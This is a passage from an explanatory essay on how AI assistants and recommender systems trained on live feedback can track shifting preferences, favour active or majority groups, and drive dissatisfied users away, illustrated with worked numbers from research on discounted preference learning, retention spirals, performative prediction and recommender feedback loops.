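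Other tests changed the preferences suddenly by replacing the reward model that supplied the verdicts. When the change came late and reversed most verdicts, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points, because its discount gives recent comparisons more weight. If the change comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but at γ = 0.95 they account for about 65% of the weight. When there was no drift, NS-DPO matched DPO.

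These results show that discounting works when recent verdicts are the ones to follow. They are less useful for choosing γ in practice. In one set of tests, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which a company usually wouldn't know. But in a smaller artificial problem, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, so a rough guess may often be good enough.

### Learning a new preference within a few hundred messages

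NS-DPO trains on a stored dataset. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested a method that can update a model after each message a user sends. They call it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. After the user replies, the model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its last answer if it had seen that reply in advance. The training signal for token i is

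log [π(token i | conversation, user's next message) / π(token i | conversation)]

If the user asks for a more formal email, the word "Hey" becomes less likely in hindsight, and training discourages it.

A 4-billion-parameter model learned from a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After just 50 interactions, its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. In another test, the simulated user's preference flipped to its opposite after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. An 8-billion-parameter model given three compatible preferences in turn, for 500 interactions each, learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones.

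A model can quickly follow one person's changing wishes without forgetting earlier lessons that still apply. But language models both played the users and judged the results. The simulated users also had clear preferences and always answered, which is often not true of real people.

This speed suits a personal copy of a model. If everybody shared the same weights, the people who had written most recently could shape the model's behavior for everyone else. SDPO makes almost no update in response to unrelated messages, which gives some protection against noise but none against an active group with consistent preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

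### What a busy week does to the assistant's memory

If a company multiplies the weight of all its old comparisons by γ every day and collects the same number of new comparisons each day, the last k days carry 1 − γ^k of the total weight. The last seven days carry 30% of the weight when γ = 0.95 and about 7% when γ = 0.99.

Suppose the company normally collects 1,000 comparisons a day on requests like the nervous presenter's, including 100 from companionship users. For one week, an online campaign gets companionship users to submit an extra 4,000 a day. Their effective weight then changes as follows:

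| Time | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 10% | 10% |
| At the end of the week | 59% | 29% |
| 30 days later | 29% | 25% |
| 60 days later | 15% | 22% |
| 90 days later | 11% | 19% |

The campaign has more influence than one would expect from the 30% and 7% figures, because the discount applies to each comparison and a busy week contains more comparisons. Companionship users briefly dominate with the shorter memory but lose most of their extra weight within two months. They never get close to a majority with the longer memory, but they still have almost twice their usual weight after three months.

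If 80% of companionship users' verdicts and 20% of programmers' favour the warm reply, it wins 56% of the weighted verdicts at the end of the week with γ = 0.95 and 38% with γ = 0.99. Starting from an even split with β = 0.1, the best policy would give the warm reply 90% of the time with γ = 0.95 and less than 1% of the time with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.95, the warm reply would keep its majority for about eight days after the campaign. If the companionship users stayed, however, the company with the longer memory (γ = 0.99) would be slow to serve them.

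Weekends matter much less at these settings. The share of personal use in Claude's traffic is nearly 15 percentage points higher at weekends. If feedback followed the same weekly cycle, the discounted share of personal use would vary over the week by about one point with γ = 0.95 and by 0.2 points with γ = 0.99. It would vary by 11 points if the learner halved the weight of its data every day.

How long the assistant should remember feedback also depends on how much it receives. With 1,000 comparisons a day, the margin of error on the share favouring warmth is about 0.5 points at γ = 0.95 and 0.2 points at γ = 0.99, if the verdicts are independent. Both are small enough to ignore. But for a language with only five comparisons a day, the margins are about 7 and 3 points. A single discount chosen for the busiest users would make the assistant forget too fast for the others, whose results would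 depend much more on chance.

### Whose regret?

A heavily used assistant has enough data to limit random noise. Deciding whose preferences it should follow is harder. Regret, which measures how far the learner's choices fall short of the best possible ones, doesn't help with that decision because it takes the people supplying the feedback as given. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026), for example, defines dynamic regret by comparing each choice with the one that would have best pleased the user who arrived at that moment. Users who never arrive therefore don't affect the total, and users who arrive but never react give the learner no feedback.

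A learner with low regret will therefore follow a population shift. If companionship users replace programmers, the best reply in each round becomes the one that companionship users like, and a learner that kept trying to please the programmers who had left would score badly. In the earlier example with 900 programmers and 100 companionship users, four different events raised the warm reply's share of verdicts from 26% to about 50%. A perfect tracker would respond to all four in the same way, even when the programmers had only been outnumbered among users giving feedback. If its own replies had driven the programmers away, it would still earn a perfect score for pleasing the users who remained.

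In NS-DPO's country experiment, too, no American in the data changes their mind. In effect, Germans, Japanese or Brazilians gradually replace the Americans, and success means agreeing with the newcomers. Son and colleagues acknowledge that such drift could come from demographic change or outside events, and they say they treat present preferences as the most important.

Following the newcomers is right if the company has moved its product from the United States to Germany and the old users have gone, but it may be wrong if the Americans are still there. Suppose 70% of Americans and 40% of Germans prefer answer A to answer B, and the assistant has equal numbers of users from both countries, so 55% of all users prefer A. If nearly all the recent feedback comes from Germans, the tracker will choose B. It would pass a test based on recent feedback while choosing the answer that most of its users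 like less.

Refusing to follow changing preferences isn't neutral either, because a model trained on all past comparisons with equal weight favours the earliest users, who have had the most time to leave feedback. Discounting older comparisons can limit that advantage, so it may reduce entrenchment when the early users were the active ones. But the company still has to identify the cause of a particular change to decide whether to follow it.

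### Can data separate the causes?

A learner that sees only which of two replies wins can't always follow changing preferences. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, constructed an extreme case with three options, such as a blunt, a moderate and a warm reply. The blunt reply always beats the warm one in some rounds and always loses to it in the others. The moderate reply nearly ties with both in every round, so it is a safe compromise. But if the pattern varies at random from round to round, every pair splits 50–50 over time. The data would look the same if a different reply were the safe one, so no method can reliably find the compromise, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

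Suk and Agarwal describe preferences that change from round to round, but two equally active groups arriving in random order would produce the same record. A label showing which group gave each verdict would solve the problem. Each group would split almost evenly whenever the moderate reply was one of the options and agree unanimously when choosing between blunt and warm. (Suk and Agarwal also show that a learner can follow important shifts efficiently, without knowing how many there will be, if preferences always form a sufficiently regular ranking.)

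Account records make the ordinary cases easier, since they show who is using the assistant, who is reacting and whether the same people's verdicts have changed. But when someone's verdict changes, their preference hasn't necessarily changed. Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved several trade-offs.

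With that much inconsistency, a single reversal is weak evidence that a user's preference has changed. If 2% of users have really changed their minds, and 10% of the others give a different answer by chance, only about one in six changed answers reflects a real change. Random reversals partly cancel out across a large group, but they matter more for a model that adapts to one person.

Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to base their decisions on fewer facts about the patients, while others' decisions seemed to vary at random. Using fewer facts could mean that people had worked out what mattered most to them or that they were getting tired. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't reveal how or why people's preferences change. Asking for reasons would help, as would asking again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that an immediate verdict can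 mislead when the consequences of an answer appear only after the person has acted on it.

Induced change is harder to identify, because even a complete history of every account doesn't show what its owner would have wanted from a different assistant. A company can estimate induced change by keeping a random group of users on the old version and later comparing the two groups, including people who have stopped using the assistant.

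## Does retraining on the users who stay drive the others away?

People who dislike an assistant can stop using it, and the company then trains the next version without their data. That version may suit similar users even less, so more of them leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this spiral mathematically. Whether it starts depends on how many people leave, how many arrive, and whose reactions reach the training data.

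### A model of staying, leaving and arriving

Time passes in rounds. People use the current version, some of them leave, newcomers arrive, and the company refits the system to everyone who is now using it. For each group,

users next round = users now × ν(loss) + newcomers

The loss measures how badly the system serves the group on average. The retention function ν converts that loss into the fraction of the group that stays, which falls as the loss rises. Refitting picks the version with the lowest average loss over all current users, so a group counts in proportion to its size. (This assumes that everyone supplies the same amount of data. Otherwise a group counts in proportion to its effective weight.)

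A fixed point is a set of group sizes that stays the same from one round to the next because arrivals equal departures in each group. For example, a group that gains 1,000 newcomers a round and keeps 80% of its members settles at 5,000. A fixed point is stable if the group sizes return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. The number of users in a real service always fluctuates, so no service will stay at an unstable fixed point for long.

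### Two groups that want opposite things

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, half of the users want the number −1 and half want +1, but the system must give everyone the same number. We can think of −1 as a blunt reply and +1 as a warm one. The loss is the squared distance between what a user wants and what they get, so the mean of what the users want minimises the average loss. Here the mean is 0, which gives every user a loss of 1.

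Let retention be exp(−c × loss), where c measures how readily people leave. Hashimoto and colleagues used c = 1, so 37% of users stay each round when the groups are balanced. Keeping 1,000 users in each group then requires 632 newcomers per group every round.

Suppose that chance produces 1,010 warm users and 990 blunt ones. The mean moves to 0.01, which lowers the warm users' loss to 0.98 and raises the blunt users' loss to 1.02. As a result, 37.5% of the warm users (379) and 36.1% of the blunt users (357) stay. After the newcomers join, there are 1,011 warm users and 989 blunt ones, so the gap has grown from 20 to 22.

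Near balance, each round multiplies the gap by

(1 + 2c) / e^c

Dividing by e^c accounts for the people who leave, because their replacements join the two groups in equal numbers and add nothing to the gap between them. The factor 1 + 2c reflects that the larger group keeps a larger share of its users.

| c | Users who stay each round, at balance | Newcomers' share of all users | Gap multiplied by |
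|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 1.10 |
| 1.26 | 28% | 72% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 14% | 86% | 0.68 |

At c = 1, the gap doubles about every seven rounds, and the system ends up giving one group almost exactly what it wants. At c = 2, a gap of 20 shrinks to 13.5 in one round and soon disappears.

This is surprising because impatient users widen the difference in retention, which one would expect to make the spiral worse. With 1,010 warm users and 990 blunt ones, the warm group's retention rate is 8% higher than the blunt group's at c = 2, compared with 4% at c = 1. But so few people stay at c = 2 that the 865 newcomers on each side nearly restore the balance every round. In this example, newcomers have to make up about 72% of users to prevent the spiral. A bare majority isn't enough, since newcomers already outnumber the people who stay at c = 1 and the spiral still happens.

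The balance at c = 2 is hardly a success for the company, which loses 86% of its users every round because its compromise pleases nobody. It also depends on newcomers influencing the system before they have had time to leave. Suppose that people give feedback only once they have stayed for a round, so a programmer who tries the assistant and dislikes it leaves no trace. Near balance, the gap in the feedback then grows each round by a factor of

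2c + e^(−c)

which is above 1 for every positive c. It is 2.4 at c = 1 and 4.1 at c = 2, so impatience now does make the spiral worse. A company moves towards this situation if it trains only on users with a substantial history, as Jin and colleagues did in their experiments with stored ChatGPT conversations.

Even when newcomers count immediately, the balance at c = 2 recovers only from limited disturbances. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join each group every round, which gives about 1,157 users in each. If an advertising campaign brings in 3,000 extra warm users in a single round, the groups are nearly equal again about 20 rounds later. If it brings in 5,000, the system moves so close to +1 that 82% of warm users stay the next round and fewer than 1% of blunt ones do. The warm group then keeps growing, even though the campaign is over and equal numbers of newcomers are joining each group. This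 is entrenchment in the strict sense, because the newcomers after the campaign are the same in both cases and only the history differs.

The squared loss produces a compromise between the groups. If the loss is the plain distance, the best single number is the median, and the larger group gets exactly what it wants as soon as it has a majority of one. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can make the balance stable in that case. An assistant trained with a weak penalty for changing its behaviour is closer to the median case than to the compromise. With β = 0.1, as calculated earlier, a 60–40 split in verdicts leads the assistant to give the warm reply 98% of the time.

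### Three hundred quiet rounds

The spiral can start even when groups don't want opposite things. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that sorted points from two groups into two classes. One boundary could serve both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Each group gained 1,000 new users a round, and users left in proportion to the classifier's error rate.

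The classifier began with similar, high accuracy on both groups. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and each refit favoured the larger group a little more. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group. That group can't have disappeared completely, because new users kept joining it. If the classifier were 50% accurate on the smaller group, that group would level off at about 2,000 users, while the larger group, whose users had little reason to leave, could grow to many times that size.

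In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly only after about 300 rounds, so early tests might not have shown a problem. Rounds are hard to convert into calendar time. Three hundred monthly updates would take 25 years, and 300 of Cursor's five-hour cycles would take about two months. But people don't reconsider which editor to use every five hours, so the decline would probably take longer than two months.

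### Equal treatment has to match the reason for leaving

A company might try to prevent the spiral by treating groups equally. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used the same kind of retention model to examine which sorts of equality would work. If retention settles at a constant rate in each group, the sizes of groups A and B approach the ratio

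A / B = (newcomers to A / newcomers to B) × (1 − ν_B) / (1 − ν_A)

If groups A and B get the same number of newcomers each round, but A keeps 90% of its members and B keeps 80%, A ends up twice as large. The groups' sizes stay in proportion to their arrivals only if their retention rates are equal.

Zhang and colleagues compared four rules for a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups from a score: the same cutoff for both groups, the same rate of "yes" decisions, the same rate of wrongly saying yes, and the same overall error rate. When people leave because of errors, the rule that equalises overall errors also equalises retention, and the groups keep their proportions. Under the other rules, one group came to dominate in the simulations, sometimes even when the other group had more newcomers. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a group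 whose share starts to fall keeps losing share.

Equal refusal rates or equally accurate answers across groups would therefore do little to keep programmers who are leaving because of an assistant's chatty tone. Equal thumbs-up rates would be an especially poor target because groups use the button differently. The company has to know why people leave, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. A system can also treat groups equally by serving them all badly, as the one that outputs 0 does.

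The groups in this study compete only because a fairness rule ties their cutoffs together. The system is given each person's group, so without the rule it would use the cutoff with the fewest errors for each group, and neither group's size would affect the other's cutoff. An assistant that could tell its users apart would be in a similar position.

### Retraining on data that the system has changed

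Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, offer a more general framework. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with settings θ, and define two kinds of solution:

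- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining would leave it unchanged.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would produce.

In one of their examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two kinds of people. It predicts a chance of 50% + θ for one kind and 50% − θ for the other. The true chances differ from 50% by μ + εθ, because the predictions partly fulfil themselves. Retraining replaces θ with the difference just observed, so

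next θ = μ + εθ

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, θ goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at the stable point, 0.25. The optimal value is higher, at μ/(1 − 2ε) or about 0.33, because a higher θ pushes outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss is sufficiently curved and smooth and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition as ε < γ/L, where ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and L limits how abruptly the loss's slope can change. If any of these conditions fails, convergence isn't guaranteed.

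Stability and optimality don't protect people who leave, because the loss is averaged only over the users who remain. In the example with −1 and +1, the average loss is 4p(1 − p), where p is the larger group's share. The loss falls from 1 at a 50–50 split to 0.36 at 90–10. A company that tracked average satisfaction would see it rise steadily as the company lost one of its two groups.

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) proved a similar result for classifiers, using ideas from the study of natural selection. They assumed that groups with above-average accuracy grow and the rest shrink. Average accuracy then never gets worse in the long run, even if nobody updates the classifier, because the population becomes easier to predict. If an ideal learner retrains at every step, only populations with a single surviving group are stable.

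Mixed populations can be stable with realistic learners. Saig and Rosenfeld showed this for learners that memorise mislabelled examples or optimise a substitute for accuracy. They also found a mix that was beneficial but unstable. An image classifier reached 93.5% accuracy when half of its users supplied ordinary photographs and half supplied mirror images, compared with 92.6% when only one group remained, but in their simulation a slight imbalance drove one group out.

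Saig and Rosenfeld assume that nobody joins from outside, whereas newcomers can restore the balance in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. Saig and Rosenfeld also warn that their theory describes only the eventual outcome, not how long it takes to get there.

In Perdomo and colleagues' original framework, the data don't depend on past populations, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. The framework can't represent a programmer who left last year and hasn't heard that the assistant has improved. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on the current state of the population as well as on the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine changes that the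 model causes with changes that would have happened anyway. Modelling an assistant's users requires both, since users may leave because of its tone while others join because a friend recommended it.

### When an experiment can cost a user

The usual advice for following changing preferences is to keep trying alternatives. In a standard bandit problem, the system loses one reward when it makes a bad choice. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied users who may leave permanently after a bad recommendation, in which case the system also loses all their future clicks. The system doesn't know each user's type and has to infer it from their reactions.

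In their example, 40% of users are of type X and 60% are of type Y, and anyone who doesn't click leaves at once:

| | Type X clicks | Type Y clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

Always recommending category 1 gets an average of 0.633 clicks per user, and always recommending category 2 gets 0.650. The best policy starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 after six clicks. Type X users are slightly more likely to click on category 2, so they make up a growing share of the users who remain.

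That policy earns the most clicks overall, but it does very little for type X users. The chance that one of them clicks six times in a row is 0.4^6, or about 0.4%, so nearly all of them leave before the system shows them the category they prefer. This happens without any change in preferences or error in learning, because the majority type determines what every user sees first.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also designed an algorithm for two types and two categories that doesn't need the click rates in advance. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero. But it learns to match the policy with the most clicks, which may lose nearly all of type X.

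### When people can go elsewhere

Leaving does less harm if another company offers something better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups of users that gradually move towards the services with the lowest loss for them, while each service retrains on its current users. In the model, apart from fragile ties, outcomes are stable only when each group uses a single service. The total loss over all users never rises as groups move and services retrain.

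With two services, everyone in the example with −1 and +1 eventually gets exactly what they want. One service starts out slightly warmer, attracts more users who prefer warmth and becomes warmer still, while the other becomes blunter. Dean and colleagues expect something similar among language models, with creative requests going to one and homework questions to another.

There are usually more groups than services, though, so some groups have to share a service. In simulations with 50 groups, adding services reduced the total loss but made some groups worse off. A small group can remain badly served even when the total loss is as low as possible, because it contributes little to the total.

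Specialisation can be wasteful when people want much the same things. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who each have a habitual provider. They choose that provider with probability τ and otherwise go to the one that serves them best. When τ is at least one half, in some cases every provider ends up fitted only to its habitual users. Some providers then do arbitrarily badly for everyone else, even though one model could have served the whole population well. A provider in this position never gets the data it would need to improve.

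Narang and colleagues tested this with census data from Alabama, using five simulated providers that predicted whether people had jobs. One provider reached only about 60% accuracy on the whole population. When it also learned from its rivals' predictions, its accuracy rose to about 78%, within roughly a point of a model trained on everyone. AI companies can do something similar by training on the outputs of other companies' models. That could teach an assistant to write better code for programmers who have left, but not necessarily what those programmers would have preferred when tastes differ.

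Usage figures are consistent with some specialisation among models. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Retraining may not be the cause, because prices and marketing also attract different people. For instance, use of xAI's models broadened beyond programming in late November 2025, around the time some consumer apps began offering one of them free.

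### How much of this applies to assistants?

In the simplest model, the system gives everyone the same number, but an assistant can adapt its replies to the context. The groups' wishes then conflict only when the assistant can't tell who is writing, as with a new user's first short message, and over traits that carry over between contexts, such as tone, caution and default length.

In the two-group model, suppose the assistant recognises the user's group from context in 90% of conversations and gives them exactly what they want, but gives the mean in the other 10%. The average loss falls to a tenth of what it was, which has the same effect as reducing c from 1 to 0.1. At balance, 90% of users now stay each round instead of 37%. The gap still grows by a factor of 1.09 per round, so one group eventually dominates the remaining 10% of conversations. But the losing group keeps about 67% of its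 members each round, compared with 2% if the assistant recognised nobody.

People also leave for reasons unrelated to the assistant's behaviour, such as price or a rival's new model. If a fraction d of each group does so every round, the multiplier becomes

(1 − d)(1 + 2c) / e^c

With 90% recognition, the balance would become stable if just 8% of users left each round for unrelated reasons, provided that newcomers of both kinds kept arriving and giving feedback.

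Turnover among paying customers is high. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports from card data on 174 million US consumers that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year, which implies an average loss of nearly 6% a month or more. The researchers examined payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and found that customers often switch or cancel, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). But people who cancel may keep using a free version and pressing its feedback buttons. The overall rate also doesn't show how many people left because of an assistant's behaviour, or whether programmers left faster than companionship users.

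Other users stay although they could leave. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) describes consumers increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, so alternatives exist. Yet MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reports that many people have settled into routines with a preferred chatbot. Habit can protect a minority by keeping its members in the training data, but in Narang and colleagues' model it can have the opposite effect if each company's loyal users are much alike.

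Dissatisfied users who stay may still stop giving feedback. This affects training the same way as leaving, and takes much less effort than finding another assistant. The retention equation then applies to the people who give feedback, not everyone with an account, so the spiral could occur while the number of users holds steady. But annoyed users may also complain more, as they seemed to in the deployed system discussed earlier. Training on those complaints gives a badly served group more effective weight, which works against the spiral, while training only on hearts provides no such correction.

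The best evidence would be retention rates for each user group before and after an update. No company appears to have published these for a deployed assistant. Hashimoto and colleagues asked people who had tried an autocomplete system whether they would use it again, which measures stated intentions rather than actual retention.

*State of AI* measures retention by model and by the month people started using it. About 40% of the users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, well above the figure for later adopters. The study suggests that these early users found a model that solved a problem no earlier one could, then built their work around it. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, which the simple retention model doesn't allow for. But people who start in the same month may want very different things. The figures also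 can't show whether retraining drove anyone away, because they compare months of adoption, not versions before and after an update.

OpenAI found that the gender gap among ChatGPT's users narrowed, which gives some reason to doubt that early users inevitably drive out everyone else. The change rules out a spiral strong enough to keep the early users' share from falling, but a weaker one is still possible, because a large enough influx of newcomers can hide a high rate of departure among them. A balance of men and women also doesn't show whether people who want blunt replies are still there.

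## What have recommender systems shown about feedback loops?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products each person sees, learned from live reactions long before AI assistants did. Researchers have simulated what happens when these systems repeatedly train on behaviour they have influenced, and have run experiments with thousands of real users. The simulations usually produce harmful loops, but the experiments find smaller and less consistent effects.

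A recommender picks a few items from a catalogue that may contain millions. People click on some and ignore the rest, but they can't react to anything the system leaves out. Their clicks then train the next version, which makes a new selection.

Suppose a music app has two songs, and half of the people who hear either song like it. By chance, the app plays the first song to 900 people and the second to 100, so the first gets 450 likes and the second gets 50. A system that counts likes will rate the first song nine times higher. If it then plays songs in proportion to their likes, the 9-to-1 split will tend to persist. If it always plays the song with the most likes, nobody will hear the second one again. Dividing likes by plays would correct the mistake, but it wouldn't help with a song the app has never played.

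### Three effects that are easy to confuse

The music app's data reflect what it played as well as what people like, a problem called exposure bias. The bias would exist even if all listeners had the same taste and were equally active.

Homogenisation means that people's behaviour becomes more alike. This can be harmless, since two people who love the same films should get similar recommendations. It does harm when people's behaviour becomes more alike than their tastes are, so that some of them miss things they would have preferred.

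Heavy users may also get better service. One possible reason is that the system has more data about each of them, which does not make the service worse for anyone else. Another is that heavy users supply most of the data for the parts of the model that everyone shares, and only this second reason involves following whoever is most active.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey, describes a cycle in which unbalanced data lead to biased recommendations, which influence what people choose and so make the data more unbalanced. Feedback loops can also change who uses a system. In a simulation in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), each new user was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The two groups started with 496 and 504 users, and the group that started with 504 ended up with 8.9% of the total.

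### What the simulations assume

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user chose exactly one item, the one with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) × P

Here rank is the item's position in the user's list, and P is the benefit the user expects from it. The expectation is nearly accurate, but position matters a great deal. An item in second place has to look 1.7 times as good as the one in first place to be chosen, and an item in tenth place has to look 6.3 times as good. (The results held for other ways of modelling the effect of position.)

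Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. When they trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained at every step on all the data so far, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and this excess similarity kept growing without a corresponding increase in benefit to users.

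The losses were uneven. Users who benefited less had generally become more like their nearest neighbour, and Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes the model represents poorly may suffer most. Every user in the simulation was equally active, so unusual tastes alone were enough to put someone at a disadvantage. The harm wasn't inevitable, because reweighting the data reduced homogenisation and increased the benefit to users in a preliminary test.

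Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real data, a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender suggested films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the recommender trained on the enlarged dataset. Its suggestions became more and more concentrated on popular films. If the dataset has D ratings, and a round adds K ratings of films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the average popularity in the data rises by

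K × θ / (D + K)

If a recommender has a million old ratings and adds 50,000 new ones, for films that average 100 more ratings each than those in the old data, the average popularity in its data rises by about 4.8 ratings per film. A large amount of old data therefore slows the feedback loop, but doesn't stop it as long as the recommender keeps recommending films that are more popular than the average in its data.

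Women made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, their recorded tastes changed more than men's and moved towards the average of the original data, which came mostly from men. Men supplied most of the data mainly because there were more of them, though they also gave more ratings each (174 on average, against 144). The result is therefore better evidence about majorities than about heavy users, and Mansoury and colleagues suggest a further study that groups people by how much they rate.

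The result also depends on how the simulated users chose films. Their chance of accepting a film depended only on its place in the list, so nobody turned down a war film because they disliked war films, and recorded tastes were bound to follow the recommendations. Mansoury and colleagues say that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. A real user who kept ignoring bad suggestions would add fewer misleading entries to that record.

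In the third simulation, people's interests do change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one user whose interest in an item can rise each time she clicks it and fall each time she ignores it. Her chance of clicking is the sigmoid of her interest, so an interest of 1 gives a 73% chance. If each reaction moves her interest by 0.01, it rises on average by 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.005, each time the system shows her the item. An interest of −1 falls at the same rate, so mild likes and dislikes both become extreme.

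In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, more accurate predictions drove a user's interests to extremes faster. Over 5,000 steps, a system that knew her exact interests did this faster than two bandit algorithms that had to learn from her clicks, because it kept serving what she already liked. Choosing items at random was slowest. If the catalogue is fixed, though, exploration could only delay the extremes, since even a random system shows every item repeatedly. Adding some randomness to an accurate system could even speed up the drift by uncovering the items she would become most attached to. The researchers found that to be certain of avoiding extremes, the catalogue must keep growing fast enough for the system to limit how often it shows any one item.

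These results follow from the assumption that clicks strengthen interest, but repetition can also weaken it, as when someone tires of a song after hearing it ten times. The model also includes only one user, so it can't show how one group's reactions affect another group's recommendations.

### Do heavy users get better recommendations?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, using Amazon customers' records for beauty, grocery and health products. They trained four recommenders on 80% of the data and held back 10% for the test. Each recommender then had to pick out a customer's held-back purchases from a list that also contained 100 random products. The researchers compared results for the 5% of customers who made the most purchases with results for everyone else.

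The recommendations were much more accurate for heavy buyers. On groceries, one of the recommenders had an average F1 score of 36% for heavy buyers and 13% for the rest. F1 combines the share of the ten recommendations that were right with the share of held-back purchases that the list included.

Part of this gap comes from the measure itself. The average grocery customer had about ten purchases, which leaves about one for the test. At most one of ten recommendations can then be right, so even a perfect list scores only 18%. With four test purchases, a perfect list would score 57%. A second measure, NDCG, avoids this limit by comparing each list with the best possible one for that customer. Heavy buyers scored 68% on it and the others 36%, so a large gap remains.

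Li and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because active users dominate the learning algorithm and because the system has too little data about the others, but their test doesn't separate these explanations. They narrowed the gap by re-ranking the lists under a fairness constraint. In the grocery example, the inactive majority's NDCG score rose from 36% to 39%, while the heavy buyers' score fell from 68% to 50%. The gap narrowed mostly because heavy buyers got worse recommendations, which suggests that much of their original advantage hadn't come at other users' expense.

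The quality of recommendations depends on more than how active a user is. *The Unfairness of Active Users and Popularity Bias in Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (2022) cites research on music listeners in which people with less mainstream tastes consistently got poor recommendations. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested fairness methods in six domains and found much larger gains for recommending places to visit than for online shopping. All of these are tests on stored data. They show that a system can serve some people better at a given moment, but they don't show that the advantage grows with each round of training.

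### Experiments on real platforms

Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate a recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. That shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates that recommenders generate 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue came from counting such clicks. To measure a recommender's effect, researchers need to know what people would have done without it.

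*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with two alternatives. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets and said whether they wanted to see more like them, without knowing which tweets the algorithm had chosen.

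The tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were angrier and more hostile to political opponents than those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So a system can get more engagement by showing people political posts they say they don't want.

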